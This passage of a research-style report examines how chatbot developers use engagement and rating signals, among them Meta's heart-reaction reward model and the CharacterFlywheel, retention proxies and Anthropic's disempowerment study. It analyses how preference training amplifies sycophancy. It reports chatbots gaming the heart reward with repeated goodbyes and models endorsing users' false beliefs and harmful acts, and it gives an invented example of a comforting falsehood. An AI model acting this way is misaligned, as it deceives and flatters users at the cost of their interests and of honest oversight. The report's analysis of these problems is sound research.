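Meta has given the fullest public account of how a company uses reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict them. They used a million logged replies and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent so that the model had enough examples to learn from. On later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time.

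Han and colleagues tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. They scored the replies of ten model versions to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The link is strong even at the low end. Han and colleagues withheld the underlying numbers, so nobody outside Meta can tell how far a typical prediction missed.

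They conclude that a developer can use P[Love] to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The correlation supports that use, but it doesn't show that a higher score means users benefit, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. If people gave hearts only for warmth, a model that detected warmth would predict them just as well. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Meta had not optimised any of the ten versions for hearts, so the correlation also doesn't show how well the score predicts reactions to a chatbot trained to raise it.

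Han and colleagues also trained such chatbots, making three versions of a Llama 3 model. Training gave the same weights to a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model in all three versions, but the weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the baseline received 1.00 heart per thousand messages, the moderate version about 1.10 (9.7 percent more) and the aggressive version about 1.28 (28 percent more). The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

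The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the moderate version and 1.28 in the aggressive one. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, the percentage losses the paper reports, 4 and 16 percent, mean little. If the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. The rate of safety violations on test prompts rose from 11.4 percent to 12.8 percent in the moderate version and 12.7 percent in the aggressive one.

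The chatbots also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes replied with a series of affectionate goodbyes.

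A certificate based on hearts would have favoured the aggressive version. Suppose we apply Maurer and Pontil's bound to the published rates, treat the million prompts per version as independent, and use the rule of de Rijke and colleagues at 95 percent confidence. The aggressive version's lower bound is about 1.16 hearts per thousand, above the baseline's upper bound of about 1.10, so it passes. The moderate version's lower bound is 0.99, so it fails, although its replies were more helpful and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes.

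### CharacterFlywheel and the pursuit of engagement

For its social chatbots, Meta made engagement the explicit goal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company judged each public version by two measures over a one-week test. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engages on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be that user's total activity over the week, such as messages sent. For $n$ users and $D$ days,

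$$\text{breadth}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with }S_i>0}.$$

Breadth is the average share of days on which people use the product. Depth is the average activity of those who use it at all, so it can rise because light users leave. If five users send 10 messages a week and five send 50, depth is 30. If the five light users quit, depth rises to 50 and breadth falls.

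Eight versions went through such tests after the public launch in July 2024, each against its predecessor. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Four of the eight versions improved both measures by more than sampling error. Not all of the gains came from better conversation. Nie and colleagues attribute the ninth version's 1.7 percent gain in breadth to letting users request images. The tests ran for one week, so they also can't show whether the extra use lasts.

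The reward model predicted these results poorly. Its main component predicts which of two replies trained annotators would find more engaging. Version 12 won 70.7 percent of comparisons with its predecessor on prompts from real users, the highest share of any version, yet in the live test breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model and set a limit of 65 percent for later versions. That limit doesn't fit their results well, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful. Across the eight versions, the published win rates correlate at about 0.5 with the gains in breadth and 0.1 with the gains in depth. Eight versions are too few for a firm estimate, but both correlations are far below the 0.95 for P[Love]. One likely reason is that Meta had trained these chatbots, unlike the ten versions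 in the earlier comparison, to score well on the reward model.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs-ups and other user signals, but chose not to optimise the chatbot directly for them. Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also press it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophantic 2025 update.

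The team tracked many other qualities, including reply length, emojis, preachy tone, needless refusals and performance on standard benchmarks. Some improved a great deal. For example, the rate at which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Others got worse. Version 7 solved 50.5 percent of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, while the Llama model it was built on solved 68.0 percent. The team also screened each release with automated safety checks and adversarial testing. All these measures describe the replies rather than how users were doing, although Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of the product.

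### What a return visit says about value

Developers have a reasonable case for using these scores. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent using ChatGPT and says the company watches whether people return, because returning shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". People tend to abandon tools that fail them. Users also know what they came for, but an annotator with a rulebook may not, which is why Meta learned from users' reactions.

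Han and colleagues supported their choice of hearts with a regression. They tested whether the share of replies that drew a given reaction on a person's first day with Meta AI predicted activity between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts and image requests. A heart share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in that period. The same increase in the thumbs-up share was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down share with 7 percent lower odds.

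The regression doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone who already likes the product, or is enthusiastic by nature, may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if the whole association were causal, the effect would be tiny. The odds of staying rise by 8 percent for every ten percentage points of heart rate, which is a hundred times the usual rate. The aggressive version raised the rate by 0.028 points, so the odds would rise by about 0.02 percent. Han and colleagues report no retention results from the live test and name retention as a signal for future work.

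How much people use a product can also distort such associations. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicts lasting activity on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Clicking seemed to predict more activity later, but once they adjusted for how many items each user had seen, it predicted less. Saving an item still predicted more. They trace a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions, quicker returns and retention, and acknowledge that the evidence is observational.

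The case for retention is strongest where people need several sessions to benefit. Slingshot AI runs Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and would ideally judge it by users' symptoms. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* that symptom questionnaires burden users and many people drop out before completing them, while the server logs every return visit. They also argue that a user who never comes back cannot benefit from further sessions.

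Zhu and colleagues' method adds more steps. A model predicts 39 kinds of user behaviour, and the developers combine 26 of them into a reward. Simulated users then talk to each candidate chatbot, and a separate model predicts whether a real user would have returned. When both the simulation and a live test showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86 percent of the time. A much cruder reward, based only on how likely a reply was to make users express agreement, produced 95 percent of the 26-part reward's predicted gain in retention, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Zhu and colleagues chose the 26-part reward after reading simulated transcripts. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users per version, it raised the share of people who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points, and the seven-day figure by 2.60.

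The live test assigned users at random but did not measure their symptoms, so it does not show whether those extra returns improved anyone's mental health. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the same company, followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Those who engaged more with the chatbot improved more, but the study had no comparison group, and people who were already getting better may have been more willing to keep using it.

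## What counts as benefit to the user, and how far ratings track it

Whether the extra return visits to Ash did anyone good depends partly on what we count as good. In one invented conversation, a widower asks a chatbot whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier. The chatbot falsely answers that it would have made no difference. He believes it, gives a thumbs-up and sleeps better that night. In another, a woman asks for help putting her savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot correctly warns her that the contract makes her liable for the restaurant's debts. She only wanted help with the paperwork, so she gives a thumbs-down.

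A certificate for thumbs-ups counts the widower's conversation as a success and the woman's as a failure. Other definitions of user benefit reverse one or both of those results.

### What benefit could mean

Satisfaction in the moment is how pleased the user is when the conversation ends. Buttons and surveys come closest to measuring this. The widower's relief is a real benefit, and he is the best judge of it. By this definition, though, the correct warning did not benefit the woman.

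Judgement in hindsight is the user's opinion after living with the results. If the restaurant fails and its creditors pursue her, the woman will probably think more highly of the warning. The widower is unlikely to change his mind, because he will probably never find out that the answer was false.

A user's informed and considered preference is what they would want from the chatbot if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The woman would almost certainly want to know about the debts, even if she then went ahead. The widower is harder to judge, because he might insist on the truth about his wife's death or might prefer not to learn something painful that he can no longer change. Either could be a considered view, so this standard doesn't rule out every comforting falsehood. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe such a preference directly. Asking the widower whether he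 would want to know the truth would reveal that there is something to know.

Measured outcomes, such as whether a refund arrived, symptoms eased or a belief is true, don't depend on the user's opinion of the chat. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define well-being broadly as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life over the longer term. Their examples include less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These outcomes can conflict, as when the widower sleeps better but holds less accurate beliefs. A developer who combines several outcomes into one score has to decide how much weight to give each, as Ozolcer and Bae did in their health-coaching pilot.

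Autonomy can be judged by the standard in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The widower's chatbot failed him on accuracy. The woman's chatbot gave her a fact and left the decision to her. If it had lectured her that financial security should matter more than friendship, it would have risked replacing her values with its own, and by this standard that could harm her even if it saved her money. Losing a skill is not in itself a loss of autonomy, and the paper gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

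For many requests these definitions agree. Someone who asks for a working spreadsheet formula is usually pleased to get one and still pleased a month later. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences works well when people can judge success immediately. They worry about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer people want to hear is often not the one that serves them best.

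### When choices do not reveal what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that inferring what users want from what they do can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and a company might use it to avoid choosing between definitions of benefit. They compare the company to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach.

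Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos, and splits that person into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average, while the time it takes would be worth 1 if the person spent it elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the average session has

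$$\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\ \text{ items and a net benefit of }\ \frac{\bar v-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The term $1/(1-q)$ is the number of items that the thoughtful self wants, and $p/(1-p)$ is the number that the person consumes after that. These unwanted items lengthen the session and reduce the benefit.

Suppose $q$ is 0.8, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $p$ is 0.5. The person wants five items, consumes six and gains 1.5. If the company makes its content more compulsive, so that $p$ rises to 0.7, sessions lengthen to about 7.3 items and the benefit falls to about 0.2. If it instead makes its content more worthwhile, so that the person wants about 6.3 items, sessions lengthen by the same amount but the benefit rises to about 2.2. A company that sees only session length cannot tell these changes apart. If $p$ reaches 0.75, the benefit becomes negative and the thoughtful self stops opening the app.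 As $p$ increases, engagement therefore rises steadily and then collapses, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

The model is theoretical. A chatbot also differs from a feed because the user has to write something to continue, which gives the thoughtful self more chances to stop. But many chatbots end their replies by offering to do more, and a user can accept with one word. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied discussions on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave illness statistics without question and then made the spiral worse by offering more. This single complaint fits the model well.

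Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that engagement is always bad. In their analogy, a host can safely refill a bowl of salad, but it is hard to tell salad from crisps by consumption alone. Their model also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones, and someone who thinks people are entitled to their impulses could reject that assumption.

### Advice that takes the user's side

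*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports experiments in which people gave higher ratings to advice that clouded their judgement. This makes ratings a less reliable guide to benefit.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47 percent endorsed the act.

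The next three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community's criticism, without knowing what the community had decided. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral, and the other varied whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

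| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Rated quality | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

"Willing to repair" covers apologising, taking the initiative to improve things and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. The replies were assigned at random, so they caused these differences. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the correlations between proxies in earlier studies.

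Participants trusted the advice less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and the effects were larger among people who saw their adviser as more objective. A survey question about how balanced the advice was might therefore favour the sycophantic version too.

A developer could certify such a gain in ratings with fairly few ratings. If the sycophantic version's average rating were 0.46 points higher, as in the live chat, about 1,260 direct ratings of each version would be enough for it to pass the rule of de Rijke and colleagues at 95 percent confidence.

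It is less clear that the participants were worse off. In the imagined disputes, the community's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due, but nobody had a real relationship at stake. In the live chat the relationships were real, but the researchers could not know who had been in the right, and some participants may have been right not to apologise, for example to a bully. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show what happened to the relationships. Some of the harm may also have been to the other person in the dispute, whom a measure of user benefit would leave out.

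The experiments also had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues tried some, but participants often read them as approval. The experiments therefore compared endorsement with disapproval, and part of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. The cause hardly matters for the woman with the restaurant contract, since a correct warning would get a lower rating either way.

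### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

Sharma and colleagues looked for losses of autonomy in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated filter first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as those about debugging code. A stronger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three parts of their definition: distortion of beliefs, of value judgements and of actions.

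A transcript seldom shows a user's values or what the user did next, so the study mainly measured "potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information. It was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the potential for distorted value judgements was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and the potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000.

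Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred. Some users adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed and then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent, but no cases for value judgements.

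Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as likely underestimates, since many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot. Errors could also push the figures up. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 percent even if there were no real cases. In validation, more than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. They warn against treating the rates as precise.

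The risk of distortion varied greatly by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. The worst cases would barely change an average rating over all conversations. Even if every conversation with severe potential for distorted beliefs changed from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

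To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up, and the rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The higher rates appear in a bar chart without exact figures, but because the baseline is near 80 percent, the gap cannot be more than about 20 points.

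Where transcripts showed signs of actualised distortion, ratings depended on whether users had noticed it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most showed no regret. They are the nearest real counterparts to the widower, although many were far worse off, with broken relationships, financial losses or legal trouble. Ratings were well below average where value judgements or actions showed signs of distortion, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases.

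Sharma and colleagues caution that people who leave ratings are not typical users and may do so mostly after very good or very bad conversations. Their analysis also treats each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The results were similar across topics, so a difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain the gap.

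Timing might explain up to about three points of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 74 percent in late 2024 to about 83 percent in the second half of 2025, and the share of conversations with potential for distortion rose over the same period. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

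Newer models may also behave differently. In later work on people who ask Claude for guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of chats overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies hardly changed how often the selected reply was disempowering. The reward model therefore didn't favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings did, but it didn't filter them out either.

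One of these tests shows that the label can be debatable. An overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies advise eating first, but one gives firm instructions, while the other explains its reasoning and leaves the decision to the user. The reward model scored the instructions higher, although the automated grader had classed them as disempowering. But someone too tired to plan lunch may be using their autonomy sensibly when they ask for a plan. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and they describe their grader as noisy.

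### Asking again later

If immediate ratings come too early, a developer could collect hindsight feedback, which is a user's rating of a conversation after its consequences have had time to appear. In a position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should measure delayed results such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals, and judge how a series of conversations develops instead of scoring single replies. The paper does not test this approach.

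Asking users in hindsight would have identified many of the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' data, but far fewer of the false beliefs, because most users who held them never stopped believing them. A developer could give users the missing facts before asking, for instance by showing a customer that the promised refund never went through. The users' answers would then be closer to informed preferences than to plain hindsight. In the widower's case, this would mean telling a grieving man that an earlier call might have saved his wife, just to improve a measurement.

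Luck also affects ratings given in hindsight. Suppose 100 people receive the woman's warning about their own restaurant contracts, and ten of the restaurants fail with debts. Some of the other 90 people will remember the warning as needless worry, even though it was correct for all 100, because each of them faced the risk. A chatbot trained on these ratings could learn to stop mentioning risks that are serious but unlikely. To correct for this, the developer would have to ask people whether the advice was good given what anyone could have known at the time, but they find it hard to ignore how things turned out.

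Delayed ratings are also scarcer than immediate ones, because some users forget the conversation or ignore the question. The longer the delay, the harder it is to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life.

A randomised trial deals with that last problem by comparing people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't, or who use a different version. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 trials of sustained use, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being. In the Luettgau trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice without becoming better off. Acting on advice is a stronger endorsement than rating it highly, so this result casts doubt on behavioural proxies as well as ratings, though it doesn't show that the chatbots did harm.

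### Whose judgement counts

Many people will object that a company should not overrule its customers. Adults often choose comfort over accuracy, and they ask friends for reassurance as well as honest criticism. The 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that Noshin and colleagues collected from the second half of 2025 give this objection some support. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some feared becoming dependent on it. But people who were isolated, traumatised or struggling with their mental health often sought affirmation on purpose and valued it. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy may be a mistake. They searched for posts about flattery and agreement on one forum, so their data show that such users exist but not how common they are.

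Claude's users also tended to cause the distortion themselves, by asking for verdicts on their partners and for messages they could copy, and they seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their own judgement. If the company decides they shouldn't have what they ask for, it replaces their values with its own, which Sharma and colleagues themselves count as a threat to autonomy.

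One reply is that a thumbs-up is only one of the user's judgements. Someone who happily sent a message the chatbot drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me" has given two opinions of the same conversation, and a developer who counts only the earlier one is also overruling the user. The guest who wants the crisps moved out of reach presents a similar choice, since the host has to go along with either the guest's urge to eat them or the guest's plan not to.

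This reply is convincing for regretted messages, but it needs a reason to prefer the later opinion. A later judgement isn't better just because it is later, since people rationalise, forget, and blame good decisions for bad luck. The best reason to prefer it is that the person usually knows more by then. The same reason favours informed preference over hindsight when the two disagree, as they may about a warning of a danger that never came.

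The reply is weaker for the widower. He never comes to regret the conversation, so a developer who wants to follow his considered preference has to guess what he would say if he knew the truth. The developer would then be acting on its own guess about his preference, so much of the charge of paternalism applies again.

Anderson and colleagues try to avoid imposing such guesses. They propose that companies offer at least one mode designed for long-term well-being, which users can choose or ignore. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could always overrule it. The woman with the restaurant contract might well choose a coach before making a large investment, and her choice would be evidence of what she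 wants on reflection. But people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one, and a person could choose the concierge on impulse.

Following ratings can go against some users' choices, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. If most users like a flattering version, a company that follows the average also gives it to the people on Reddit who wanted ChatGPT to skip the praise and answer the question. Offering a choice of modes would respect more of these preferences than a single release.

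## How sycophancy raises approval while benefit falls

In the worked example, the developer had 10,000 sessions, approval rose from 0.60 to an estimated 0.70, and the certificate allowed the switch. Now suppose that in a fifth of those sessions the user holds a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and the new chatbot tends to agree. We count a session as beneficial if the user ends it better informed or better able to make a decision.

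| Sessions | Share | Approval, old | Approval, new | Benefit, old | Benefit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistaken belief | 80% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistaken belief | 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Average benefit falls by 0.06. Users with a mistaken belief account for 60 percent of the gain in approval and all of the loss in benefit.

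### Why the certificate still holds

These numbers are consistent with every premise of the certificate. Suppose that users with a mistaken belief approve of 95 percent of the replies that agree with them and 45 percent of the replies that correct them. The old chatbot agrees with them 30 percent of the time and the new one 90 percent, which produces the approval rates in the table. Agreeing replies then have an importance weight of 3 and corrections a weight of 1/7, both within the cap of 5. The log contains many replies of each kind, and the users and their reactions to a given reply are the same for both chatbots. If agreeing replies benefit 15 percent of these users and corrections benefit 65 percent, this also produces the benefit figures.

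With a million logged sessions instead of 10,000, the certified gain in approval would rise from 0.018 to about 0.092, but users would still lose 0.06 in benefit. Even if the developer had recorded benefit in all 10,000 sessions, they could not quite have proved the loss with Hoeffding's inequality, because the margin on a direct comparison is 0.061, slightly more than the loss.

The share of sessions involving a mistaken belief, one fifth, is arbitrary and probably high for most products. But the other users gain no benefit in this example, so the average benefit falls however few people are mistaken. If the friendlier replies raised the other users' benefit from 0.50 to 0.52, the average would fall only when more than one session in 16 involved a mistaken belief. If benefit is defined as satisfaction in the moment, there is no loss.

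### How optimisation amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training (RLHF) would produce a chatbot like this one. They call a reply sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Preference training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. If we write $\eta=1/\beta$, a larger $\eta$ means stronger optimisation. The best possible solution then gives each reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ the probability

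$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_x},$$

where $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It follows that any behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance, across the starting model's own replies, with that factor.

For agreement with a false belief, this gives a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\eta r}$ over its agreeing and its correcting replies. Training changes the probability of agreement by

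$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore increases if and only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, meaning that agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In the example, agreement rises from 30 to 90 percent, which requires $m_1$ to be 21 times $m_0$. If all agreeing replies had one reward and all corrections had a lower one, a difference of about 3 points would produce this rise at $\eta=1$.

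The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the damage when the starting model rarely agrees with the false belief. If it agreed only once in a thousand replies, the same training would raise the rate to about 2 percent. The risk is greatest when the starting model is about as likely to agree with the user as to correct them.

Because the factor is exponential, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90 percent of agreeing replies score −0.5, and the other 10 percent score 3. Agreeing replies are worse on average, so weak optimisation makes them slightly rarer. But at $\eta=1$, agreement rises from 30 percent to about 52 percent. A developer who checked for sycophancy only early in training could therefore see it fall and miss the later rise. Shapira and colleagues prove that the difference in average reward determines the direction of this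 change only when optimisation is weak.

They prove a similar result for best-of-$N$ selection, in which the chatbot drafts $N$ replies and shows the user the one with the highest reward. The share of sycophantic replies changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correction, and $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher than this one. If every agreeing reply outscored every correction, a model that agrees 30 percent of the time would agree 76 percent of the time with four drafts. If the reward had nothing to do with agreement, selection would change nothing. That is roughly what Sharma and colleagues saw when selection by Anthropic's reward model hardly affected how often replies were disempowering.

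### How raters put agreement into the reward

Only choices between an agreeing reply and a correction can teach a reward model to prefer one kind over the other. Shapira and colleagues average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average reward for corrections. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy whenever the average is above zero.

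The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing reply is so bad that 99 percent choose the correction. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours corrections.

No reward model fits people's choices perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that allows for error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward is certain to favour agreement once the average log-odds of choosing agreement exceed about 0.22. That threshold corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55.5 percent of the time.

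Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes the bias stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They don't test this, but it matters for certificates because the person who presses thumbs-up is nearly always the one who asked the question.

### What the experiments found

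Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

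Shapira and colleagues then had a model draft replies to the same prompts and selected the best by reward. Choosing from more drafts increased sycophancy on prompts where the agreeing replies had scored higher, and reduced it where the corrections had. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. This is good evidence for the mechanism, especially as a different model had written the replies used to sort the prompts. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is in everyday use, because the replies came from models instructed to agree or correct, the questions had clear factual answers, and the reward favoured the correction on most prompts.

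Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac1\eta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

In our example, this would bring agreement back down to 30 percent, the starting model's rate, but no lower. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that don't increase sycophancy. A single penalty for all false-belief prompts is more practical. They tested neither version, but they cite earlier experiments in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

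The penalty needs a detector that distinguishes agreement from politeness, and the developer has to know which beliefs are false. Training against an imperfect detector would also reward sycophantic replies that it misses, such as those that endorse a false belief indirectly.

This correction returns agreement to 30 percent and approval among mistaken users to 0.60, for an overall average approval of 0.64. Benefit is 0.50, so users are no worse off than before. But the lower bound on approval is now 0.572, below the old chatbot's upper bound of 0.614, so the rule would reject this version even though it would approve the sycophantic one.

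### Preference data, judges and user profiles

Raters' general preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three large sets of human comparisons on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

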